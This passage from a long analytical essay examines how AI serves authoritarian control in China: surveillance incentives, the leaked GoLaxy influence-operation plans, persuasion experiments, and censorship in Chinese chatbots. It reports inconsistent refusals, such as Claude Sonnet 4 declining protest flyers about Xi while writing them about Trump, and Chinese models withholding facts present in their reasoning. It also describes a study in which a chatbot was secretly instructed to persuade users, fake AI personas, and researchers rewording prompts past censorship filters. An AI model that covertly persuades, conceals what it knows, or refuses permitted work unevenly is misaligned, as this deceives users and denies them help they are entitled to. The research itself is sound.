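This puts his threshold at *F* / (*F* + *M*). If missing a threat would hurt him 99 times as much as a false alarm, he flags everyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of being a threat, though most people just above that line are harmless. The party raised *M* in the same way when it disciplined thousands of officials over outbreaks, and officials responded by locking down low-risk districts. Most of the harm from those errors fell on the people they confined. Much of what Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute to prediction may therefore come from how the party rewards and punishes its officials.

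The scale of the lockdowns supports Pan's argument, since they affected up to 300 million people, about one in five of the population. The system in the example wrongly flags one person in 100 after one check, and one in 10,000 after two independent checks. Molly Roberts suggested in the same interview that greater accuracy may reduce backlash and so strengthen surveillance. People may also resent software less than they resent human spies. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023), which used a survey experiment with college students in two regions of China, found that digital surveillance was less likely than in-person surveillance to undermine trust between people.

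Henan is a partial exception. Officials there gave red codes to little more than 1,000 people, yet the case made national headlines and two of the officials lost their posts over it. The abuse was unusually easy to see because the victims knew they were not infected and could compare screenshots. If a secret system wrongly flags someone as a political risk, that person may never learn why the police called, and so has much less evidence to show others.

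### Managing the stability figures

Anastasopoulos and Lian's third argument, which Farrell and his co-authors also made, is that officials distort the data. Better software helps less with this problem. Beijing judges local officials partly on whether they prevent protests and petitions, which they can do by settling disputes or by stopping people from complaining. Suppose two cities each have 50 angry groups. The first city pays 30 of them what it owes, and the other 20 protest. The second pays nobody but keeps 45 groups from travelling, so only five protest. The second city looks more stable because it has a quarter as many protests.

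The red codes in Zhengzhou could have had this effect. If they had worked as intended, the city would have recorded fewer protests, and the health database would have shown 1,317 more infection risks. Anyone who later used either record to judge the mood in Henan would have been misled about the bank customers, however good their model was. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that the data can also be distorted in the opposite direction. When leaders demand vigilance instead of calm, local officials have reason to exaggerate threats, and the firms that sell them surveillance systems have reason to exaggerate how well the systems work.

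National figures from 2022 are also hard to interpret. Reported infections fell in the second half of October, around the time of the party congress, and Pei cannot tell whether local governments had tightened restrictions or the health authorities had hidden cases. Freedom House recorded fewer protests around the congress too, and suggests that either tighter security or heavier censorship could explain the drop. In December the official infection counts were far too low. The National Health Commission reported 4,128 new infections on 23 December, but later identified that date as the peak of a wave that had infected 80 per cent of the population, by one official's estimate.

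In Henan, national news coverage of the depositors exposed what the official data had concealed, and the city investigated only after that coverage. The correction did not last. About three weeks after the punishments, Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported that more depositors' codes had turned red, and many said theirs turned green again as soon as they called the city's hotline.

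## Tailored propaganda: paid commentators, GoLaxy and persuasion experiments

Officials in Zhengzhou restricted bank customers' movements to try to stop them from protesting. Propaganda can discourage protest less visibly, by convincing people that the government deserves their support or that protest is hopeless, or by distracting them. Whether cheap, tailored messages help a regime depends on whether people read them and what they do afterwards.

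### Propaganda before AI

Chinese internet users call the government's paid commentators the "50-cent party", after the sum they supposedly earn per post. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) studied them in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument*, using leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of one district in Jiangxi province. The emails contained more than 43,000 posts from 2013 and 2014, nearly all by people who worked for government offices. The commentators hardly ever argued with critics. About 80 per cent of their posts praised the country, the party or its heroes, and many came in bursts when protest seemed more likely. King and colleagues concluded that the aim was to change the subject, since an argument would have kept people thinking about the grievance. They extrapolated from this district to estimate that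 the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year.

A language model could write all of those posts for about $45,000, assuming 100 tokens a post and a price of $1 per million tokens. But the state already had plenty of people to write them. In *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), Ohlberg writes that much of the commenting relies on government employees and volunteers, including a part-time network of 20 million people organised through the Communist Youth League. Companies sell apps that let officials assign tasks to commentators, hand out talking points and check who has posted. The apps automate some of the work, but most still need people to run them.

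Much of this propaganda convinces nobody, and the political scientist Haifeng Huang has tried to explain why governments use it anyway. For *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), he surveyed students at a Chinese university. Those with more exposure to political education did not think better of the government, but they thought it was stronger and were less willing to join in dissent. A government that can make every student sit through such classes must have money and obedient officials. *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), based on Huang's later experiments in China, found that crude propaganda can lower people's opinion of the regime while still deterring them from protest. It may therefore keep people quiet for now but make them less loyal in the long run.

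If Huang is right, AI could weaken this kind of propaganda. A display of strength is convincing because a weak government could not afford it. At the price above, anyone can produce a million patriotic comments for $100, so a large number of comments is no longer good evidence that a government is strong, though a stadium filled with cheering civil servants still is.

*Spin Dictators* (2022), by Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman, describes rulers who use little open violence and stay in power mainly because most people think they are competent. These rulers have the most to gain from convincing messages, but they also tend to leave critics some room to reply. A ruler who depends on fear can silence his critics, but people have less reason to believe what he says.

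Propaganda can change beliefs, especially when a government controls what people read. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the staggered introduction of new textbooks across Chinese provinces between 2004 and 2010 to measure their effect on students. Students who had used the new books thought better of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets, although the evidence on their behaviour was mixed.

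Propaganda can also backfire. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with better and worse radio reception. After Hitler took power, Nazi broadcasts increased antisemitic acts where antisemitism had historically been strong, but reduced them where it had been weak. Everyone heard the same programme. A propagandist who could send each group a different message might avoid putting some listeners off.

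### How GoLaxy planned to tailor its messages

GoLaxy, a data company in Beijing, offered to do this. It began as a commercial offshoot of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, and by 2009 it was selling opinion monitoring to governments and businesses. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts that in April 2025 someone sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of the company's internal documents. He and his colleague Brett Benson later made them public.

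Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, analysed the documents, and The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* summarises its findings. GoLaxy's main product, GoPro, combined roughly five steps.

1. The system collects social media posts and adds records from other databases. GoLaxy's files on Taiwan hold about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every inhabitant.
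2. It selects targets and builds profiles of them. GoLaxy claimed to have sifted 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong around the time of the 2020 national security law, and to have found about 3,000 key people and more than 100 opinion leaders.
3. Operators create personas, fake users who each have a consistent identity. One project planned at least 100 of them for Taiwan, able to chat in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English.
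4. A language model writes messages in the style of the intended audience. The Record names the Chinese model DeepSeek as the one GoLaxy used.
5. A central dashboard makes hundreds of accounts post, comment and repost. The monitoring tools from the first step also track which topics are spreading, so operators can see whether a message has caught on and adjust the next one.

Much of the evidence for this is sales material. According to NewsDay's *Inside China's surveillance and propaganda industries*, the files include pitch decks, brochures and sales targets, along with complaints from disgruntled employees. The claim about Hong Kong is the kind a company would make to a customer, and it does not show that anyone there changed their mind.

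There is better evidence that parts of the system were running. A weekly monitoring report from late 2023, before Taiwan's election, covered 634,448 items of online content. GoLaxy's client list includes China's internet regulator and a military unit that runs psychological operations against Taiwan. Doublethink Lab found four social media accounts that it confidently attributes to GoLaxy, partly because the company's engineers had followed or befriended two of them.

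Goldstein and Benson argued in a Salt Lake Tribune essay (2025) that GoLaxy was already carrying out subtle AI influence operations. The company denied the allegations when reporters asked. Ohlberg is more cautious, writing that the accounts in the files were at an early stage of development, that GoLaxy had trouble creating fake people on Facebook, and that it was short of money. Because Western platforms look for coordinated accounts, each persona had to post from its own device and keep to one time zone. These precautions make a persona harder to detect, but they also make it expensive to run a thousand of them. Four accounts are weak evidence of a large campaign, although a successful covert campaign would also leave few traces.

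Inside China, many of these difficulties disappear. The platforms work with the government, so fake users don't have to hide from them, and officials can delete opposing posts. Ohlberg thinks generative AI matters more for China's operations abroad, where the state has too few people who write foreign languages well.

### Police who still needed hundreds of staff

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese police operation in more detail than is available for GoLaxy's campaigns. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the chatbot to polish regular reports on "cyber special operations". According to one report, 300 operators in the user's province worked on Chinese and foreign platforms, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The operators had tried Chinese models that they could run on their own computers, and they used AI for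 monitoring, translation, profiling and writing. OpenAI could not verify all of this, but it found matching activity online, including rare hashtags that the user had mentioned.

The operation reached very few people abroad. The user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3 per cent) drew more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI found videos from the police's attempt to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and none had more than four views.

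The operators had more success with individual critics. They said they had provoked a dissident named Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted his account and that a search for his name brought up impostors. The user also described police putting up posters about suspects in their home towns and making false accusations to their employers. Some dissidents reportedly posted less or gave up. These tactics resemble the Stasi's "decomposition" more than persuasion, and they require detailed knowledge of only a few people.

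Newer operations have not done better with the wider public. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, one of which probably belonged to a private company working for Chinese provincial governments. Most of the posts that OpenAI traced to the other group drew little or no response, and it found no sign that either group had influenced a wider debate. A Russian operation in OpenAI's February report helps explain why. Some of its AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. Views probably depended more on the popularity of the account that posted a message, which a language model does not provide, than on the text.

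These results come from foreign platforms, and only from operations that OpenAI or the platforms caught. The user also reported millions of posts on Chinese networks, but nobody has published figures on how many people read them or what effect they had.

### What the persuasion experiments found

AI can persuade people who are willing to talk to it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. Participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's side on average, compared with people who had no conversation. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

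The models persuaded mainly by supplying large amounts of information. Telling them to use facts and evidence worked better than seven other approaches, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's morals, but it also made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under others. A regime that controls the press would have less reason to worry about anyone checking the claims. It also would not need the best model, because extra training made a small, freely available one about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

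*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about 10 points. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift remained weeks later.

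Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare and to win. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters reduced AI's lead only slightly. The lead vanished when the researchers made the AI's replies as short and slow as the debaters', which suggests that AI's advantage came from how fast it produces information. In another test, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did, so it can affect what people do as well as what they say.

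### How much does personalisation add?

The models needed to know little about the person to produce these large effects. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's opening opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, gender, party and other details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. This effect is real, but about a twentieth the size of the effect of the conversation itself.

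*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives a much larger figure, citing Salvi and colleagues (2025) as showing that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent over AI without personal data. But Salvi and colleagues obtained that figure by comparing personalised AI with human debaters, so it combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of using AI instead of a human. It is also a change in odds, so if two debaters were equally likely to win, an 81 per cent increase in one side's odds would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 64 per cent.

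A police file contains far more than age and party. It may include debts, illnesses and the names of friends, and no experiment has tested messages based on such details. Roberts told Truex that studies of targeting had not found huge effects, but that it might still work on a few very important people. The police harassment of Hui Bo is closer to that kind of targeting than GoLaxy's promise to tailor messages for whole populations.

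### Getting people to listen

In most of these experiments, researchers paid participants to discuss politics. David Rand, who worked on both of the 2025 studies, warned that chatbots persuade only people who engage with them (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much difference this makes. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

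The covert arguments raised the share of people taking the chatbot's side by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance on that measure. The single open conversation raised it by 21 points. Even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to create more openings, 40 per cent of the covert group never saw the message. Those who did were not much more persuaded, probably because a typical mention was only 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some people also noticed the covert arguments, and the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

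The table shows the main results on a scale of 0 to 100. The figures for Velez and colleagues are converted from a five-point scale, and the questions differed between studies, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Country | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a 200-word AI message (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | UK | About 7 |
| One conversation with AI (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | UK | 9.4 |
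| One conversation with AI about a candidate (Lin and colleagues, 2025) | US | About 4 |
| The same | Canada and Poland | About 10 |
| One conversation with an elite debater (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | UK | About 8 |
| One conversation with AI in the same contest | UK | About 13 |
| One openly persuasive conversation with AI (Velez and colleagues, 2026) | US | About 12 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion by AI (Velez and colleagues, 2026) | US | About 1 |

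The low figure for covert persuasion is probably the best guide to what fake accounts can achieve, since they also have to slip a political message into a conversation about something else. But an authoritarian state can do more than a chatbot company to get people's attention. It can put a message in every textbook, as China did, or make a platform show it to everyone. It could also control the chatbots people already use, which would reach those who bring up politics themselves.

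### Evidence from inside autocracies

All of the AI experiments in the table took place in democracies. The closest evidence from an autocracy is about ordinary propaganda. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) showed more than 6,800 people in China clips from television dramas, newscasts and state-backed social media accounts. The nationalist clips made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility lasted up to a week. But the clips did not change viewers' opinions of the government's performance or their stated willingness to protest, which are the attitudes most likely to affect whether an autocrat stays in power.

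Attention is scarce in China too, even for banned information. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave students at Beijing universities free software to bypass the country's internet controls. Nearly half never used it, and access alone had almost no effect on what the students knew or believed. Students came to seek out foreign news on their own only if the researchers had temporarily encouraged them to read it. A regime may gain more from this lack of interest than from any propaganda it writes.

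Anyone who repeats the AI experiments in an autocracy will have to deal with preference falsification. A participant who praises the government after talking to a chatbot may have changed his mind, or he may suspect that officials will read his answers. A follow-up survey would not distinguish the two. Researchers would need to measure what he does in private or use a method that hides individual answers.

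### From changed opinions to a surviving regime

A chatbot can strongly influence the people who talk to it but have little effect on national opinion if few people do. Suppose 5 per cent of adults have one political conversation with a government chatbot, and it moves each of them by 9.4 points. Average opinion among all adults then moves by about half a point. If 40 per cent of the effect remains a month later, the shift has fallen to about 0.2 points.

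An autocrat could improve on this by silencing his rivals. Pan told Truex that she doubts the experimental effects will carry over to real elections, because all sides will use the same tools to compete for limited attention. In a country that permits only one side, repeated conversations might add up. If each month's conversation moved a person by 10 points and 40 per cent of the total shift remained by the next, the shift just after a conversation would approach 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, then fall to about 7 before the next one. This assumes that people keep talking to the chatbot and that later conversations are as persuasive as the first. In weekly surveys, Velez and colleagues found no sign that the covert effect grew, though their messages were weak.

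However, people discount what they hear from the state. Fake accounts can avoid this problem, but they work less well once everyone suspects them. Chinese internet users already use "50-cent" as an insult for anyone who defends the government, and Pan notes that social media users now often respond to a post by asking whether AI made it. That suspicion harms the regime's genuine supporters as well as the fake ones. It may also harm the regime's critics, because a protester's real video is easier to dismiss.

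Many autocrats only need people to stay at home rather than protest. That takes less persuasion than winning their support, because most people already have good reasons not to risk arrest. False information may be enough. The police operators OpenAI described created accounts that posed as well-known dissidents, some on a platform the dissidents had not yet joined. During a protest, such an account could announce that the organisers had called it off.

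How much this would achieve depends on whom it reached. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in 1978 of 100 people who will each riot once enough others have started. One will start alone, one will join when he sees one other person rioting, one when he sees two, and so on, so all 100 end up rioting. If someone persuades the person who needs to see one other to wait for two, only the first person riots. If someone instead persuades the ten most reluctant people never to join, the other 90 still riot.

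Real crowds depend less on any one person, because many people are equally cautious and any of them might go next. But the example still shows why an average shift of 1 point, or even 10, is a poor guide to whether a protest will grow. It also shows that a propagandist would need to identify the people who would join early, who may not know this about themselves beforehand, as many East Germans did not in 1989.

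*Propaganda and Protest in Autocracies* (Carter and Carter, 2021), which covers state newspapers in 30 countries, offers more direct evidence on unrest. When a newspaper's praise for the regime rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a protest the next day fell by about 15 per cent. Half the effect disappeared within five to ten days, and little remained after a month. Governments may have taken other measures on the same days, such as sending out more police, so propaganda may not have caused the whole drop.

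Propaganda whose effect fades within weeks could still save a regime in a crisis, since the protests that bring down rulers often last only days or weeks. AI would help by letting officials respond within minutes, before a rumour or a call to gather had spread. A brief effect helps much less in ordinary times, because people's grievances outlast it. It would also do little to prevent coups, because army officers can see the state of the economy and the treasury for themselves and know that the regime is behind the online praise.

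Automated propaganda can also make the regime's own monitoring less accurate. Pan points out that the models that help governments sort information also produce much more of it, so sorting it may not get easier overall. In China, a 2016 directive made government offices at every level responsible for responding quickly to surges of public anger, which gives a county with a factory dispute one more reason to hide the complaints. It can now do this by posting large numbers of cheerful comments. If 1,000 residents post about the dispute, 600 of them angrily, and the county adds 4,000 approving posts from fake accounts, the share of angry posts falls from 60 to 12 per cent. The central government's software will then report that the county is content, unless it can recognise the fakes.

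## State-approved chatbots in China

People go to chatbots with their own questions, while fake accounts have to compete for attention. The Chinese government blocks ChatGPT and other Western chatbots, and it makes Chinese companies restrict what their chatbots write about politics. Researchers can test the effect of these restrictions by asking the chatbots questions, so there is good evidence about the answers but much less about what users think of them.

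### What a company must do before release

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. If a product could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before releasing it. By 31 October 2026 companies had registered 1,245 services, plus 955 apps that run on registered models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals a year earlier were 611 and 306.

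The detailed tests come from a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, describes the main requirements. A company must prepare 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the chatbot's responses must be acceptable. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, the chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions that it should refuse.

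To pass, a chatbot must refuse no more than 5 per cent of harmless questions. But companies probably write these questions themselves, as CEIAS notes, so a chatbot can pass and still refuse innocent questions that come close to a sensitive subject.

These pass marks leave room for many mistakes. Suppose a chatbot that barely passes receives 100 million questions a day and should refuse one in 1,000. If users' questions resemble those in the test, it will answer 5,000 forbidden questions and refuse almost 5 million harmless ones each day.

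CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* that it is unclear how closely companies follow the standards as they rush to release new models. The regulator does check, however, and Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote its account of a 2025 campaign in which one company stopped using "questionable data sources" and others improved their filters. Officials also disagree about how far to go, and some hesitate to regulate too much because they fear holding back China's AI industry, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025).

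### Where the controls sit

A company can control an answer at five points.

1. It chooses the training data, the text from which the model learns. Censors have already removed much of the dissent from Chinese websites.
2. It tunes the model, which means training it further on examples of good and bad answers until it refuses certain questions or repeats the official position.
3. Separate software checks the user's question and can block it before the model starts to answer.
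4. If the chatbot searches the web first, the software can stop the process before or after the search results arrive.
5. The software checks the answer while the model is writing it and can delete it from the screen.

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented in February 2026, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues located the last three controls. They wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese censorship. In March 2025, they put each question to five chatbots, five times each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They also recorded the data passing between the chatbot and the browser, which showed whether the software had blocked the question, the search or the answer.

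| Chatbot | Questions blocked at least once (simplified Chinese) | Where most blocking happened |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 76% | Answer |
| Kimi | 49% | Answer |
| DeepSeek | 38% | Answer |
| Qwen | 30% | Question |
| Doubao | 6% | Question |

The question filters were very consistent. Four of the five chatbots always blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in Chinese. The answer filters were erratic because a model words its answer differently each time. In 349 cases, a chatbot blocked its answer to a question at least once, but it did so on all five attempts in only 29 of those cases. DeepSeek often deleted its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" because the answer contained Xi Jinping's name. Ablove and colleagues eventually got past both kinds of filter for every blocked question by rewording their requests.

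The study counted only blocking by separate software, not refusals or evasions that come from tuning, so the low figure for Doubao does not show that it answers frankly. The researchers also worked outside mainland China, and the chatbots may behave differently inside it.

Filters are most useful to the state during a crisis, because a company can update a keyword list much faster than it can retrain a model. The rules require an update at least once a week. A keyword list also doesn't have to be trained on examples of dissent, which partly avoids the authoritarian data problem. In August 2025 China Media Project asked several chatbots about the protests in Jiangyou that followed the bullying of a schoolgirl. Two refused at once. DeepSeek began describing the protests, then its whole answer disappeared. Baidu's Ernie gave what looked like a prepared statement, calling the phrase "Jiangyou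 police beat people" inaccurate on the grounds that police officers protect people's lives and property. But Chinese internet users were already writing "soy sauce", which sounds like Jiangyou, and two of the chatbots recognized the term and gave some information about the protests.

### Chinese and foreign models compared

Pan and Xu tested the models without the filters that companies add to their apps. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Most of the models dated from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o were from 2025.

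When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. The difference in accuracy was smaller. The Chinese models gave completely inaccurate responses 8 to 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

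Censored training data could explain some of this, but Pan and Xu doubt that it explains all of it. They give three main reasons.

- Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If Chinese-language data were the whole cause, the Chinese models should have been far more open in English.
- On 30 less sensitive topics, the Chinese models refused much less often and the gap with American models narrowed. Weaker technology or a generally cautious design would have affected those topics too.
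- ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect.

None of these reasons is conclusive. Censored data would also leave the largest gaps on the most sensitive topics, so the second reason is stronger evidence against weak technology as an explanation than against censored data. ChatGLM came from an academic group, which may have had other reasons to restrict it less. Pan and Xu warn that their study doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals.

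The refusals are better evidence that companies restricted the models deliberately. A model that had never read about Liu Xiaobo would be more likely to invent an answer than to apologise and say it can only provide objective information. CEIAS also cites a study by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, who compared the notes DeepSeek writes while working on an answer with the answer itself. Sensitive facts appeared in the notes, but the answer omitted or reworded them. In those cases the model had the information, and its tuning probably kept it from the user.

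Newer models also repeat official positions when the question has nothing to do with China. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four of them the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. On sensitive topics such as human rights and political opposition, Kimi switched to Chinese government rhetoric in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. On the ten topics where this happened most, the four models did it in an average of 24 per cent of answers in English and 59 per cent in Chinese. An AI model scored the answers, and CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, through an intermediary that may have altered some of the models. Even so, a user in China who asks how another country treats its opposition may get only Beijing's position on interference in other countries' affairs.

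### State media in American models

Beijing influences the Chinese text from which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models learn, even though it does not regulate those companies. Waight and colleagues traced this influence in six studies. In a large public collection of web text used to train language models, they found 3.1 million Chinese documents that shared long passages with articles the state had written or selected. These made up 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning some political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. Most of the matching documents were not on known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would not remove them.

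To see whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained a small American model, Llama 2, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news had a weaker effect. The training also changed the model's answers in English. This weakens Pan and Xu's first reason, because Chinese training data could also affect a Chinese model's answers in English.

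The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Without knowing which answer was which, nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. On questions not about China, the figure was about 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance. The pattern also held for questions real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

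The last study extended the comparison to other countries. Of its 6,051 prompts, 4,941 concerned 37 countries where at least 70 per cent of a language's speakers live. The less free a country's media, the more often models gave a more favourable answer in its own language than in English. The researchers later found the same pattern in GPT-5.5, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. They have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence the models.

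The comparison across countries shows only a correlation, and another AI model judged the answers. It chose the more favourable of two answers without measuring how much they differed, so a high percentage could reflect many small differences. But the training experiment makes state media a plausible cause. If state media is the cause, American companies' chatbots may describe a government such as Turkmenistan's more favourably in its own language, even though it has no authority over those companies.

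### Does a handful of chatbots make information easier to control?

Margaret Roberts, who studied Chinese censorship with King and Pan, told Truex that AI is centralizing information again. Before cable television, people got most of their news from a few channels, which governments could easily co-opt. The internet gave people millions of sources. Now many people take their questions to a few chatbots, and China can block the foreign ones and regulate the rest. People with technical skills can still find other tools, she said, but most people will use DeepSeek.

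The number of registered chatbots matters less than the differences between the companies that run them, because all of them answer to the same regulator. China Media Project found that DeepSeek would not discuss the 2023 trial of the journalist Huang Xueqin, while Ernie and Doubao described it in detail. Kimi used deleted WeChat articles to answer a question about a driver who had rammed a crowd outside a primary school. A user who tries several chatbots can therefore learn things that one of them withholds, at least until the regulator notices and intervenes.

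New rules can also reduce this variety. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reported that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-designed chatbot characters in July 2026, ahead of rules on humanlike AI. Those rules were not mainly about politics, but they left users with fewer alternatives to the companies' own chatbots.

Pan's main counterargument is that Chinese companies release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and alter them. The company can't update a keyword list or delete answers on a copy that runs on someone's own computer. The tuning remains, and CEIAS cites a study that found downloaded copies of DeepSeek-R1 were still censored. But people can weaken the tuning by training the model further, and the notes DeepSeek writes suggest that much of the missing information is still in the model.

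Few ordinary users are likely to do this, because it takes skill, a powerful computer and some awareness that the original answers are incomplete. A downloaded model also lacks information about events after its training unless it can search the web, and a search within China returns censored results. Open-weight models are therefore more useful for learning about 1989 than about a current protest. Government policy could also reduce the supply of these models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies. If such limits led companies to stop publishing their models, Chinese users would lose access to new ones too.

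Some people in China also reach foreign models through relay servers, which pass on their requests and hide where they come from. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) describes a large network of them. In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned software developers about the security risks of relays (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). That suggests real demand for foreign models, but developers may mostly want help with programming.

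Foreign models also sometimes refuse to help critics. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten commercial models, nearly all American. On average, they refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Two other models refused none of the requests, so companies can avoid these refusals if they choose.

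Even a censored chatbot can help people challenge officials. Roberts suggested that AI could do some of the work of the civil society groups that China has suppressed, such as searching government documents for evidence in a case against a local authority. She has found that DeepSeek refuses to analyse some Chinese legal documents and misreads others. Still, a villager challenging a land seizure may not need to ask about anything the filters block.

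### What users do and believe

Ablove and colleagues cite a figure of more than 600 million users of approved AI services in China in 2024. That shows how many people the controls could affect, but not how many ask about politics. Waight and colleagues found Chinese-language political questions in records of real ChatGPT conversations and on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. But they selected questions that mentioned Xi or the party, so their sample can't show how common such questions are, and the ChatGPT users may have lived outside China.

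These studies tested only chatbots, so they do not show whether Chinese users believe the answers. Pan and Xu suspect that well-informed people ask sensitive questions mainly to test the system and learn little from a refusal. Someone who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo is more vulnerable, because he may accept a false answer or stop looking. But if he seldom asks about politics, the chatbot has little effect on him. Similarly, free access to foreign websites had little effect on its own for the students in Chen and Yang's experiment.

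Users may also allow for bias. Truex says his unpublished research suggested that readers of the *People's Daily* know it is propaganda and can still learn from it. Allowing for bias may be harder with a chatbot, which is often right about recipes and homework and does not look like a government newspaper. But an answer that vanishes halfway through is a clear sign of censorship. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan her relatives' trip to the Great Wall when it erased the whole conversation, apparently because the section they wanted to visit had a connection with Mao Zedong. Tuning is harder to notice than this kind of filtering, so it probably misleads people more and does less to remind them that someone is controlling the answers.

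The state could also use chatbots to learn what people want to know but would not ask in public. Many Chinese services require a mobile phone number, which in mainland China is linked to the owner's identity card, so a company could often trace a question to the person who asked it. None of these studies shows that the police use such records. If they did and people found out, users would become as careful with chatbots as they are with private messages.

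## Iran from 2022 to 2026

In January 2026, millions of people tried to overthrow Iran's government, testing its surveillance in a way that China's has not yet been tested. Iranians elect a president and a parliament, but the Supreme Leader, a senior cleric, has final authority. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the regime's most feared armed force, reports directly to him.

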